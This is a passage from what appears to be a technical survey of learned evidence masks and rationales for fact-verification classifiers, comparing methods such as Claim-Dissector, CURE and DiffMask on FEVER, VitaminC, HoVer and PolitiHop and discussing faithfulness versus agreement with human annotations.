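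They checked by hand whether the selected words would make sense to a reader. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they judged the words a good explanation of the verdict for 88% of the refuted claims and 67% of the supported ones, or 75% overall. These judgements concern plausibility and, like the accuracy scores, don't show whether RoBERTa relied on the words.

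## Experiments that compare masks with words chosen by people

Portelli and colleagues looked at the selected words before judging whether they explained the verdict, which makes it easy to be generous. A stricter test is to compare the mask with words that people chose without seeing any mask. The usual score is *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 100 if the two sets of words are identical and 0 if they share no words.

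### Decisive words from Wikipedia's edit history

Marking words by hand is slow, so Schuster and colleagues took most of their word labels from edits. Their dataset, VitaminC, has over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs, built from more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact and some artificial revisions. Annotators wrote claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other does not.

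Suppose an editor changes "The bridge opened in 1927" to "The bridge opened in 1934". The old sentence supports the claim "The bridge opened before 1930" and the new one refutes it. The two sentences differ only in the year, so the year must determine the correct verdict. Comparing them labels every token of the old sentence, 1 for "1927" and 0 for the rest, without anyone having to mark words. Training on labels like these, a by-product of data collected for something else, is called *distant supervision*.

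The masker itself follows the same plan as TokenMasker, with newer networks. The frozen verifier is ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT whose layers share their weights. A second ALBERT reads the claim and the evidence and produces the mask, using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation during training. Schuster and colleagues trained it in two ways:

- In the unsupervised version, the masker learns only from the deletion loss.
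- In the distantly supervised version, the loss has an extra term that rewards the masker for hiding the words the edit changed and keeping the others.

Their paper reports neither the temperature τ nor the penalty weight λ. The released masker, which was trained on edits, uses a λ of 0.2 and no contiguity term. The edit term has a weight of 1 and the unsupervised loss a weight of 0.3. The released settings don't list a temperature.

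### What the edits added

Schuster and colleagues compared both maskers with the words that changed in real revisions and with words that people had marked in 300 examples. The recall figures below are calculated from the precision and F1 scores.

| The masker learns from | F1, edited words | F1, human marks | Precision, human marks | Recall, human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the verifier | 31.2 | 37.3 | 31.1% | about 47% |
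| the verifier and the edits | 59.1 | 47.4 | 36.9% | about 66% |

The edits raised the score against edited words by 28 points but the score against human marks by only 10. Some of the 28-point gain comes only from the masker learning what Wikipedia edits look like.

Most of the second gain is in recall. For every 100 words that people marked, the unsupervised masker hides about 150 words, 47 of them marked. The distantly supervised masker hides about 180, 66 of them marked. That is 19 more marked words, but also about ten more unmarked ones. Although this masker learns from the edits, nearly two thirds of the words it hides are unmarked.

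One likely reason is that the words changed in an edit only roughly match the words a person would mark. If an editor corrects "4 March" to "9 March", only the number changes, but a person might well mark the whole date. An editor may also tidy the style while updating the fact, in which case some of the changed words have nothing to do with the claim.

### Evidence for a fact and explanations of a verdict

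A more basic problem than noisy labels is that the edits and the human marks may show something different from what a mask is meant to show. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, distinguish *local explanations* from *evidence*. A local explanation gives the reasons behind a particular model's prediction. It is specific to that model, so there is no correct answer to compare it with. Evidence lets a user quickly check whether the prediction is right. It depends on the task, so it is the same for every model and people can mark it.

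Their example is the sentence "A horror movie that lacks cohesion". Horror films tend to get lower ratings than other films, so a classifier may learn to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review. The word then belongs in an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but no expert would mark it as evidence that the reviewer disliked the film.

Pruthi and colleagues want evidence, and they train for it openly, using film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify the rating. Their results show how loosely agreement with people can be tied to a classifier:

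| Method | Learns from human marks | Accuracy of the classifier | F1, human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention | no | 93.1% | 27.7 |
| Attention trained to match the marks | yes | 93.2% | 43.1 |
| Extractor without a classifier | yes | – | 42.6 |
| Classifier and extractor, using the predicted label | yes | 93.2% | 46.3 |

The third method doesn't classify reviews, so its selections can't explain a classification. They still match people's selections far better than a working classifier's attention does, because the method learned from 1,200 marked reviews what people tend to mark.

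They ran the same comparison on sentences from news articles, where the classifier had to detect propaganda and was wrong more often. F1 was 41.2 when the extractor received the classifier's predicted label and 45.0 when it received the correct one. Using the correct label is clearly better for finding evidence, but it would be a mistake for explaining a classifier, because wrong predictions need explanations too, and the words behind them are unlikely to be the ones that justify the right answer.

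### How edit supervision can make a mask less faithful

The edits in VitaminC show which words matter to the fact, but the edit term doesn't test whether the frozen verifier uses those words. The term's gradient reaches the masker without passing through the verifier, so it would be the same even if the verifier had random weights.

Suppose the claim is that the bridge opened before 1930, and the evidence is "The bridge opened in 1927". A flawed verifier might ignore the year and output "supported" whenever "bridge" and "opened" are both visible, and NEI otherwise.

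| Hidden words | F1 against the edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "1927" | 100 | supported |
| "opened" | 0 | NEI |
| "opened" and "1927" | 67 | NEI |

Hiding "opened" alone is a smallest deletion mask and accurately shows how this verifier works, but its F1 is zero, while the mask with a perfect F1 doesn't change the verdict. A masker that learns only from the verifier isn't rewarded for hiding the year, but the edit term adds that reward. A compromise such as the third row would look like a reasonable mask that finds the decisive word and one extra. A mask can therefore agree more with the words people chose and be less faithful to the verifier.

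How much this matters depends on the verifier. If a verifier uses the edited words properly, its verdict should change when the old sentence in a VitaminC pair is swapped for the new one. Schuster and colleagues found that a verifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56% of these pairs, compared with 86% for one trained with VitaminC. For the FEVER verifier, edit labels would often reward the masker for hiding words whose content made no difference to the verdict. The labels are a much better guess at which words affect the verdict of a verifier trained with VitaminC, such as the one behind the released masker, because it was trained on such changes.

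A simple fix would be to use the edit labels only for pairs on which the frozen verifier changes its verdict. For those pairs, we know that at least some of the edited words affect this verifier. The labels could still include edited words that it ignores, though, and they would omit any unedited words that must also be hidden to produce NEI.

The check also catches a fault that masking can miss. Another flawed verifier might output "supported" whenever the sentence mentions the bridge's opening and any year at all. Hiding "1927" would change its verdict to NEI, so the mask would pass that test and have a perfect F1. Yet the verifier would also output "supported" for 1934, and only replacing the year would reveal that it never compares the year with 1930.

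For the two maskers in the table of results, Schuster and colleagues report only the agreement, not how often the masks changed the verdict to NEI. If the edit-trained masks did so as often as the others while hiding no more words, the extra agreement would have involved no trade-off. The edit-trained masker is still the better choice for highlighting important words for a human fact-checker, but there is no good reason to prefer it for finding out what the verifier relies on.

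### Token scores inside the verifier

A separate masker is not the only way to get a rationale. Fajcik, Motlicek and Smrz (2022), in *Claim-Dissector*, built a verifier that computes a score for every evidence token as part of reaching its verdict. For each claim it reads about 240 sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. Every token *w* gets three scores, one for each verdict *y*, and the verdict's probability is

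*p*(*y*) = sum over all tokens of exp(score of *w* for *y*) / the same sum added up over all three verdicts

A token with a high score for "refuted" adds directly to the probability of that verdict. Training uses the correct verdicts and the sentences people marked as relevant in FEVER, but no word-level labels.

To make the scores pick out a few words, the loss includes an *L2 penalty*, the average of the squared scores. Because of the exponential, a large contribution is cheaper if it comes from one token. Raising one token's score from 0 to 5 adds about 147 to the sum and costs 25 in squared scores. Getting the same 147 from 25 tokens takes a score of about 1.93 for each, which costs 93. (For very small contributions, spreading them out is cheaper.)

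The sum shows exactly how much each token position contributed, but the *word* in that position was not necessarily responsible. The scores come from the last stages of the network, where the position of "opened" may already carry information about "1927". Hiding a high-scoring word at the input might leave the verdict unchanged if other positions can supply the same information. The built-in scores therefore need the same deletion test as a mask.

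Fajcik and colleagues also trained a masker for comparison, in the manner of TokenMasker and VitaminC. They trained the verifier on 75% of the training data and the masker on the other 25%. Unlike Schuster and colleagues, they give the temperature schedule: τ starts at 1, stays there for 100 steps, then falls in a straight line to 0.1 at step 700. After that they use the straight-through version, with gradients computed at τ = 0.1. (Their printed formula charges the masker for kept tokens instead of hidden ones. This is presumably a slip, since both parts of the loss would then favour hiding everything.)

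Their placeholder is unusual because its embedding is learned together with the masker. Training can therefore produce an embedding that pushes the verifier towards NEI wherever the placeholder appears. Training would then put less pressure on the masker to replace the decisive words.

### How closely do people agree with one another?

To compare the two methods, Fajcik et al. collected a small dataset, TLR-FEVER. Four of their colleagues with a background in language processing each annotated 100 claims from FEVER's development set, of which 94 remained after corrections. The annotators saw the claim, the marked evidence sentences, the article titles and the correct verdict. In every sentence, they had to highlight the minimal part that they found important for supporting or refuting the claim.

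That last instruction makes the marks more suitable for evaluating a deletion mask than a sufficiency mask, because a sufficiency mask that kept only one of two sentences stating the same fact would lose recall.

For each claim, F1 is the highest score against any of the four annotators, so a method only has to match one of them.

| Selected words | F1 |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the evidence sentences | 52 |
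| Claim-Dissector, without the L2 penalty | 60 |
| Tokens that also occur in the claim | 63 |
| Masker | 71 |
| Claim-Dissector | 77 |
| An average annotator | 85 |

Selecting every token, as in the first row, gives perfect recall, so an F1 of 52 means that the best-matching annotator marked roughly a third of the tokens. In the pairs that Shah and colleagues annotated, people marked about 9% of the words, so selecting everything would score 17. We therefore can't determine which masker is better by comparing the score of 71 here with the 37.3 on VitaminC.

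The last row is a rough ceiling. People who followed the same instructions and saw the same sentences and verdicts still disagreed enough to score 85 rather than 100. Fajcik and colleagues call 85 a lower bound, because each annotator could match only three others while each method could match any of four. A method could therefore score above 85 without being better than a person. VitaminC's word marks have no comparable published ceiling, so it is hard to say how far 47.4 is from the best possible score.

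The masker covers a little over half of the range from 52 to 85, and Claim-Dissector about three quarters. Fajcik and colleagues found the difference between the two statistically significant. They suspect that masked text distorts the verifier's output, because the verifier wasn't trained on such text, and that this misleads the masker. The learned placeholder is another possible cause. But the masker could also score lower because its selections are more faithful and the verifier uses some words that people wouldn't mark, and F1 can't distinguish between these explanations.

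All the machine scores are somewhat inflated, because Fajcik and colleagues chose the score above which a token counts as selected by maximising F1 on the same 94 claims, and they recorded the best F1 reached during training. F1 peaked and then fell as training went on, so the result depends on when training stops. It also depends on the penalty weight. A weight of 0.002 worked for the medium-sized model but left a larger one with no useful token scores, and they had to reduce it to 0.0005.

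Removing the L2 penalty lowers F1 against the words people chose from 77 to 60, below the score for simply selecting words that occur in the claim. Yet accuracy on FEVER hardly changes, going from 79.6% to 79.7%. The verifiers trained with and without the penalty may rely on different words and happen to be equally accurate, or they may rely on much the same words, with the penalty only making the scores tidier and so easier for people to recognise. Agreement with people can't distinguish these explanations, but removing the top-scoring words from both verifiers' inputs would help to do so.

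### When low agreement is the right result

Agreement with people is evidence about a verifier when the masker has never learned from human marks or edits, because such a masker can only find the decisive words through the verifier. If it matches people much better than simple rules do, the most natural explanation is that the verifier reacts to the words people consider decisive. The masker's score of 71, against 63 for a rule based on words shared with the claim, is modest evidence of this. The evidence would be stronger if the masker also beat random masks of the same size and with the same types of word.

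This inference fails once the masker is trained on edits, because the agreement could come entirely from the edits. The agreement then supports only the claim that the highlighted words will probably help a person check the fact.

The choice of test cases can also hide disagreement. In another experiment, Fajcik and colleagues showed five people two evidence sentences for each of 100 claims. One sentence had the largest weight in Claim-Dissector's verdict, and the other had an equal or higher relevance score. For 73% of the claims, at least three people preferred the sentence with the largest weight. But the verifier had classified all 100 claims correctly, and the words that lead to a correct verdict are more likely to look sensible.

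TLR-FEVER has a similar bias, because it contains only claims that have genuine evidence. Fajcik and colleagues let their system search news articles instead of Wikipedia. For the claim "Weapons are being smuggled into Estonia", it found an article about weapons being smuggled into Somalia, treated this as its main refuting evidence and output "refuted". A person asked to mark the words that refute the claim should mark none, since smuggling into Somalia has no bearing on Estonia. A faithful rationale would still have to include words from the article, perhaps "Somalia", so its F1 would be zero. A masker that selected nothing would score well here but hide the system's error.

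## Comparisons of masking methods on claims that need several pieces of evidence

One verifier treated irrelevant text as evidence when it used an article about Somalia to refute a claim about Estonia. This error is harder to avoid when a claim needs facts from several sources, because the search must return more sentences, and some of them only look relevant.

Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, collected about 26,000 *multi-hop* claims, which need facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. More than 87% of the claims in FEVER need only one article. One HoVer claim says that the Ford Fusion dates from model year 2006 and that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART racing season drives it in a NASCAR series. One article gives the car's model year, another names the rookie as Patrick Carpentier, and a third says that Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion. His name connects the last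 two articles but doesn't appear in the claim, so a masker that favours words shared with the claim would hide it.

As in the example of the powerful voice, a deletion mask needs to hide only one necessary fact, here "2006", while a sufficiency mask has to keep them all. The comparisons below use sufficiency masks. HoVer also has no NEI verdict for a deletion mask to target, because Jiang and colleagues merged "refuted" and NEI into "not supported". In a check of 100 claims, another annotator's verdict matched the majority's 63% of the time with three verdicts and 90% with two.

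The merger is also a problem for sufficiency masks. A claim without any evidence counts as "not supported" too, so a good verifier would still give that verdict with every evidence word hidden. The smallest sufficiency mask might therefore leave nothing visible for half of the claims in HoVer's development set.

### What counts as noise

In *Denoising Rationalization for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Multi-granular Explainer*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call a retrieved sentence *noise evidence* if it resembles the claim but doesn't help to verify it. A rationale is noisy if it includes words from such sentences. Their method, CURE, tries to select the sentences needed to verify the claim and the important words within them. In their version of HoVer, each claim comes with five pieces of evidence, and people had marked an average of 3.4 as necessary.

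One of their examples is a claim that links the Port McArthur Tidal Wetlands to the Gulf of Carpentaria. Annotators marked a sentence that places the wetlands on the gulf's coast. They did not mark two other sentences, one that places the wetlands opposite the Sir Edward Pellew islands and one that places those islands in the gulf. Together, these two sentences also place the wetlands at the gulf, so a verifier could reasonably use them, but any word selected from them counts as noise because the annotators did not mark it. A faithful rationale may therefore have to include some of this noise.

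### How CURE builds a mask

The frozen verifier pairs each piece of evidence with the claim and encodes the pair with RoBERTa. Each pair exchanges information with the others through a single summary vector, and a final network combines these vectors into a verdict.

Two small networks, called *explainers*, take the verifier's internal vectors as input. One produces a mask over tokens and the other a mask over sentences, both with hard concrete gates, which can reach exactly 0 or 1. A token stays visible only if both masks keep it, so hiding a sentence hides all its tokens. A hidden sentence also loses its connections to the other sentences and its influence on the final verdict, so its content can't reach the verdict through the summary vectors.

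The two explainers train together on the five-term loss that Si and colleagues used in 2023. The weights in brackets are for HoVer.

- *Fidelity* (1) is the distance between the logits on the full and the masked evidence.
- *Consistency* (0.1) is large if the token explainer favours words in a sentence that the sentence explainer hides.
- *Sentence salience* (1) pulls the sentence mask towards the human labels.
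- *Token salience* (0.15) pulls the token scores towards those from *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up the verifier's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- *L0* (0.2) is the length penalty.

The sentence labels train the sentence explainer directly and affect the token explainer through the consistency term.

### Noiselessness and fidelity distance

Si and colleagues measure noise by comparing two shares, each averaged over sentences:

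*noiselessness* = 1 − (share of tokens kept in unmarked sentences) / (share of tokens kept in marked sentences)

Suppose there are three sentences of ten tokens each, two marked and one unmarked. A mask that keeps four tokens in one marked sentence, six in the other and one in the unmarked sentence has shares of 0.5 for the marked sentences and 0.1 for the unmarked one, so its noiselessness is 0.8. Keeping every token gives 0, and a negative score means that the mask keeps a larger share of the unmarked sentences than of the marked ones. But a mask that keeps only a single "the" in a marked sentence gets a perfect score of 1, so Si and colleagues recommend considering noiselessness together with accuracy, which here is how often the verifier's verdict on the masked evidence is correct.

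The *fidelity distance* is the first term of the loss, used as a test score. Lower is better, but a low distance does not guarantee that the verdict stays the same. If the logits for "supported" and "not supported" change from 3.0 and 0.0 to 2.8 and 0.1, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22, and the verdict stays the same. If they change from 0.1 and 0.0 to 0.0 and 0.1, the distance is 0.14, but the verdict flips.

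### Results on HoVer

The main competing methods are DiffMask (De Cao and colleagues), a sufficiency masker, and VMASK (Chen and Ji), a classifier with a built-in word mask. VMASK has no fidelity distance because it does not explain the frozen verifier. The shares of kept tokens come from the 2023 version of the CURE paper, in which Si and colleagues reported both the numerator and the denominator of the noiselessness ratio.

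| Method | Tokens kept, marked sentences | Tokens kept, other sentences | Noiselessness | Fidelity distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, scored on its own choice of sentences | 70% | 3% | 0.95 | 0.23 | 77.0% |
| CURE, scored on the sentences people marked | 70% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.23 | 77.0% |
| DiffMask | 18% | 6% | 0.65 | 1.16 | 71.5% |
| VMASK | 54% | 34% | 0.37 | – | 74.4% |
| LIME | 10% | 3% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 50.0% |
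| Integrated gradients | 45% | 37% | 0.19 | 0.71 | 50.0% |
| SHAP | 74% | 68% | 0.09 | 2.61 | 59.8% |

On the sentences that people marked, CURE scores 0.75 for noiselessness and DiffMask scores 0.65. Si and colleagues report this as the fair comparison, but their main result for CURE is 0.95. That score treats the sentences that CURE selected as the marked ones, so it mostly measures whether CURE's two explainers agree with each other.

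The gap in fidelity distance, 0.23 against 1.16, is also hard to interpret. CURE trains on this distance, whereas DiffMask trains on the more lenient KL divergence. CURE also keeps far more text. If sentences are about equally long, it leaves roughly half of the evidence tokens visible, compared with about 14% for DiffMask. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes this problem for language models, where a faithfulness score can improve simply because more of the input remains. A fairer test would make both methods keep the same number of tokens.

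The frozen verifier is right 80.0% of the time on the full evidence, so CURE's masks reduce its accuracy by three percentage points, a net loss of about 120 correct verdicts on the 4,000 development claims. More than 120 verdicts may have changed, because some could have gone from wrong to right. The baseline for judging these accuracies should be higher than 50%, because a verifier that Jiang and colleagues tested without any evidence was right 63.7% of the time.

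LIME's results show that noiselessness and fidelity distance can mean little without accuracy. The development set has 2,000 claims for each verdict, and with LIME's masks the verifier had an accuracy of exactly 50% and a *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, of 0.333. A verifier that gives every claim the same verdict would get the same scores. Yet LIME did better than DiffMask on both measures, even though DiffMask's masks preserved much more of the verifier's accuracy.

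### How much comes from the sentence labels?

Unlike the token-level methods in the table, CURE learned from human sentence labels. Si and colleagues removed CURE's loss terms one at a time on HoVer and on LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop, two datasets of political claims whose evidence comes from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. All scores below use the human-marked sentences.

| Term removed | HoVer, noiselessness | HoVer, distance | LIAR-PLUS, noiselessness | LIAR-PLUS, distance | PolitiHop, noiselessness | PolitiHop, distance |
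|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| sentence salience | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| consistency | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| token salience | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

CURE's lead over DiffMask in noiselessness on HoVer depends on sentence labels. Without them, its noiselessness falls to 0.50, below DiffMask's 0.65. Its accuracy is still higher (73.0% against 71.5%), but it keeps 36% of the tokens in marked sentences, twice DiffMask's 18%.

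Removing the consistency term makes almost no difference on HoVer but halves noiselessness on LIAR-PLUS. Si and colleagues suggest that LIAR-PLUS needs more complex rationales. Each LIAR-PLUS claim also comes with ten pieces of evidence, compared with five in HoVer, and this may make agreement between the explainers more useful.

On PolitiHop, removing the labels improved the fidelity distance from 0.32 to 0.26. Keeping more text can't explain this, because the version without labels kept fewer tokens, 34% instead of 55% in the marked sentences and 29% instead of 33% in the others. With the labels, the masks agreed better with people but preserved the verifier's output less well. Edit labels can create the same conflict for deletion masks.

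The labels are imperfect. In one LIAR-PLUS example, the marked sentences include an invitation to click for more about PolitiFact and how it selects facts to check. CURE kept most of the words in that line, and they count as correct under the noiselessness metric.

CURE's sentence masks can also be compared with those of a simple pipeline from DeYoung and colleagues, which learned from the same kind of labels and trains a sentence selector and a classifier separately. On HoVer, CURE's sentence selection had an F1 of 0.938 and the pipeline's had 0.943, while selecting all five pieces of evidence would give roughly 0.8. CURE did better on PolitiHop, at 0.69 against 0.64, and slightly better on LIAR-PLUS.

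### Agreement with people on the words

Sentence labels can't show whether a mask finds the right words within a sentence. Si and colleagues therefore had three annotators mark individual tokens for 150 claims from HoVer's development set. The annotators marked about 20% of the tokens, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect).

| Method | Macro F1 | Rank correlation with the marks |
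|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| VMASK | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Macro F1 here apparently averages one score for the kept tokens and one for the hidden tokens, since LIME's recall is too high for a method that keeps so few words. If so, hiding every token would score about 0.44, so VMASK's 0.52 is only slightly better than that, and none of these figures are comparable with the F1 scores on FEVER or VitaminC. The table has no result for DiffMask, the competing method most similar to CURE.

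CURE had an advantage here as well. The annotators saw which sentences had a positive label and were instructed to focus on them. A method that has learned to predict the sentence labels can therefore score well partly by avoiding the other sentences. Scoring only the tokens inside positively labeled sentences would remove most of this advantage.

In a separate study, three people rated the rationales for 50 claims from 1 to 5. CURE scored highest on "correctness" (whether a reader could work out the true verdict from the rationale) and "faithfulness" (whether a reader could work out the verifier's verdict from it). DiffMask scored highest on freedom from noise but much lower on the other two. The raters agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.88. However, the "faithfulness" rating is still a human judgement, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The "correctness" and "faithfulness"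 ratings also favour longer rationales, because a reader can guess more from half of the text than from a seventh of it.

### When the length penalty hides too much

Si and colleagues attribute DiffMask's low ratings to its L0 penalty, which they say leads it to mask almost all tokens. But on HoVer, DiffMask keeps 14% of tokens on average, not far below the 20% that people marked, so its masks may be bad mainly because they keep the wrong words. Some masks could still be nearly empty, and an L0 penalty favours these for "not supported" claims if the verifier gives that verdict without evidence.

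CURE uses the same penalty, which its paper lists as a limitation. According to the paper, the penalty puts too much emphasis on short rationales, can lower accuracy and makes the results sensitive to the settings. CURE uses a penalty weight of 0.1 for LIAR-PLUS, 0.2 for HoVer and 0.45 for PolitiHop. The paper doesn't include results at neighbouring weights, which would show how much of CURE's lead depends on these choices.

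### A clean mask on a weak verifier

On PolitiHop, CURE's noiselessness is 0.87 on the sentences it selects and 0.41 on those selected by humans, while DiffMask, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all score between −0.02 and 0.02. These scores make PolitiHop look like one of CURE's best results, but the verdicts do not support that conclusion.

Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues built the dataset in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020) from 500 real claims with the verdicts "true", "half-true" and "false". About a quarter of the claims need only one sentence of evidence, compared with 83% in FEVER. The dataset is small, with 592 training and 141 development examples, and most of its claims are false. Always choosing "false" gives an accuracy of 69.5% and a macro F1 of 0.27 on the development examples.

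Always choosing "false" gets 98 of the 141 examples right, an accuracy of 69.5%. With CURE's masks, the verifier has the same accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.32. With the masks from LIME and integrated gradients, its accuracy and macro F1 are both the same as for always choosing "false". Even on the full evidence, the frozen verifier gets only 101 examples right, three more than always choosing "false".

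The verifier's macro F1 on the full evidence isn't reported, so it may recognise some true and half-true claims. But if a verifier outputs "false" for almost everything, hardly any sentence affects its verdict, and a faithful mask need not favour the relevant ones. The near-zero scores of the other four methods might then accurately describe the verifier, and CURE's clean masks might mostly reflect the labels it learned from. In either case, they reveal little about how the verifier reasons.

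### Masks on word types and on connections

VMASK has a different weakness on multi-hop claims. Chen and Ji designed it for ordinary text classification and gave each *word type* one probability of being kept, wherever the word appears. "Carpentaria" therefore gets the same probability in a sentence that settles the claim as in one that doesn't. If the version in the HoVer comparison works the same way, it can only separate marked from unmarked sentences by their vocabulary.

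VMASK puts a mask layer between the word embeddings and the rest of the classifier, and trains it with the classifier using Gumbel-softmax. Its penalty is the KL divergence from a 50% prior, so it pushes a useless word's probability of being kept towards 50%, not zero. Si and colleagues counted a word as kept if this probability was above 50%, so the choice could be nearly arbitrary for useless words. They also suspect that information leaking through soft masks raises the accuracy of methods like VMASK.

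An earlier method masks the connections between pieces of evidence. Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022), in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*, used FEVEROUS, a dataset whose evidence includes both sentences and table cells. Each claim had 20 pieces of evidence, about four of them marked. A graph network passed information between all the pieces. Si and colleagues froze its weights and learned either a *node mask*, which weakens the content of a piece, or an *edge mask*, which weakens the flow of information from one piece to another. Another layer then selected the pieces for the rationale.

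| Mask | Human labels | F1, selected evidence | Exactly the marked evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | no | 80.1 | 45.3% | 85.2% |
| Node | no | 70.5 | 38.6% | 82.3% |
| Edge | yes | 80.5 | 48.2% | 85.3% |
| Node | yes | 84.5 | 56.2% | 81.5% |
| Both | yes | 85.8 | 61.9% | 82.2% |

The original model's accuracy was 85.6%. Training on human evidence labels raised the node mask's F1 by 14 points but barely helped the edge mask, probably because people had marked pieces of evidence and not the connections between them. The node mask's accuracy fell slightly with this training, so, as on PolitiHop, better agreement with people didn't mean better verdicts.

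The edge mask removed about 367 of 420 connections and lowered accuracy by around two points, so most of the exchange between pieces of evidence was unnecessary for the verdict. The pieces themselves may still have been necessary, because each one keeps its own content when its connections are removed, and the final layer can still use that content.

### Learned masks and gradients in language models

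In the HoVer comparison, learned masks preserved the verifier's accuracy much better than integrated gradients did. This may be partly because Si and colleagues kept every token with a positive gradient score, however small. Researchers have since compared the two approaches on larger language models, but for the different task of finding the internal parts that produce an answer.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced a benchmark for this task and found that gradient-based attribution and learned masks were among the best methods. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with a new kind of learned mask, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. They tested the mask on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

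Their method has no sparsity penalty and no random gates. Each internal part has a score, and every training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random budget *k*, the number of parts to keep.
2. Add the same constant to all the scores and apply a sigmoid, choosing the constant so that the results add up to *k*.
3. Use the results as the shares of each part's normal activity to keep, and replace the rest with its activity on a different input.
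4. Change the scores so that the model still prefers its original answer.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of one, the shares are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of two, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every part's share rises with the budget, so a single training run ranks all the parts. A researcher can therefore choose the size after training instead of retraining with another λ.

The leaderboard score averages how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives across selections of many sizes. It can exceed 1 because the reduced model may prefer that answer more strongly than the full one, and large selections count for most of it. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called *compactness*, which rewards small selections that preserve the answer. On this measure, their method scored better than integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type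 of part. A hard concrete mask trained at one fixed sparsity scored worse than even a basic method that multiplies gradients by changes in activity. Training such masks at many sparsities helped, but they still scored below their method and took about 50 times as much computation.

These results don't show which method would be best for evidence masks. The new method produces one ranking of internal parts for a whole dataset, whereas an evidence masker has to choose different words for each claim. It also replaces a part's activity with real activity from another input, not with a blank. The random budget could still be used for evidence masks. A masker could output a score for each evidence token and train with a different number of visible tokens at every step, which would remove the need to choose λ. Arora and colleagues mention, as future work, a network that produces scores for each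 input.

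## How classifiers respond to partly erased evidence

Evidence masks put blanks into sentences, but most verifiers are trained only on complete ones. A sentence with blanks is an *out-of-distribution input*, unlike anything in the training data. If the verdict changes to NEI, the cause may be the missing information or the blanks themselves. Sufficiency masks have a similar problem, because a verifier may give a high-confidence verdict on two words surrounded by blanks for reasons that have little to do with those words.

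Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to explaining a classifier by its response to a mask symbol that never appeared in its training data. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from that data, but the response to an unfamiliar symbol depends largely on other things, such as the classifier's random initial weights. Hase et al. consider the usual objection, that nobody can tell whether a classifier does worse on masked text because information is missing or because the text looks strange, too weak. They answer that for a single trained classifier, the cause of the changed output is clearly the replacement of certain words.

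One example is a BERT classifier trained to rate the sentiment of single words. Hiding the only word leaves just a mask token, so every explanation compares the word's score with the mask token's score. The mask token's score is close to arbitrary because that training included no examples of it. Two classifiers that rate every word identically could therefore get different explanations if they score the mask token differently.

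### Ways to hide a word

Hase and colleagues measured how much a classifier's accuracy depends on how tokens are hidden. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten random seeds each, to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another (SNLI) and to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2). They then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in several ways and compared the accuracies.

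The two best methods were replacing words with the mask token and using an *attention mask*, which leaves words in place but prevents the other tokens from drawing information from them. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Replacing embeddings with zeros did up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2.

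The mask token probably did well because BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained to predict masked words. ESIM, the verifier used in the original TokenMasker, was not pretrained this way, so the result may not apply to it.

| Method | What the verifier receives | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | a special symbol | the symbol is new to the classification task |
| Attention mask | the other words, in their old positions | only works in networks that use attention |
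| Deletion | a shorter text without gaps | can create a new statement ("is not a singer" becomes "is a singer") |
| Zero vector | an embedding made up of zeros | probably resembles no real word |
| Scaled embedding | a weakened version of the word | the word leaks through unless the scale is exactly zero |
| Unknown-word embedding | the symbol for words outside the vocabulary | suggests a rare word, perhaps a name |
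| Learned placeholder | an embedding trained with the masker | can itself push the verifier towards NEI |
| Sampled words | a complete sentence with plausible fillers | the fillers may restore or contradict the hidden fact |

Hase and colleagues tested filling the erased positions with words sampled from BERT or RoBERTa, combining the classifier's predictions over ten fillings. This was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method and over ten times slower, although sampled words seem the most natural choice because the classifier never receives a blank. The comparison is not quite fair, because they took a majority vote over ten random masks per text for the other methods but could run only one mask for this one.

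In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a masker for a frozen classifier that assigns DNA sequences to groups of organisms. They multiplied each token's embedding by a number between 0 and 1, which is the same as blending it with a placeholder of zeros. Scaling changes the vector's length but not its direction, so a weakened token does not turn into a different one. Berman and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it leaves the token identifiable, as other soft masks do.

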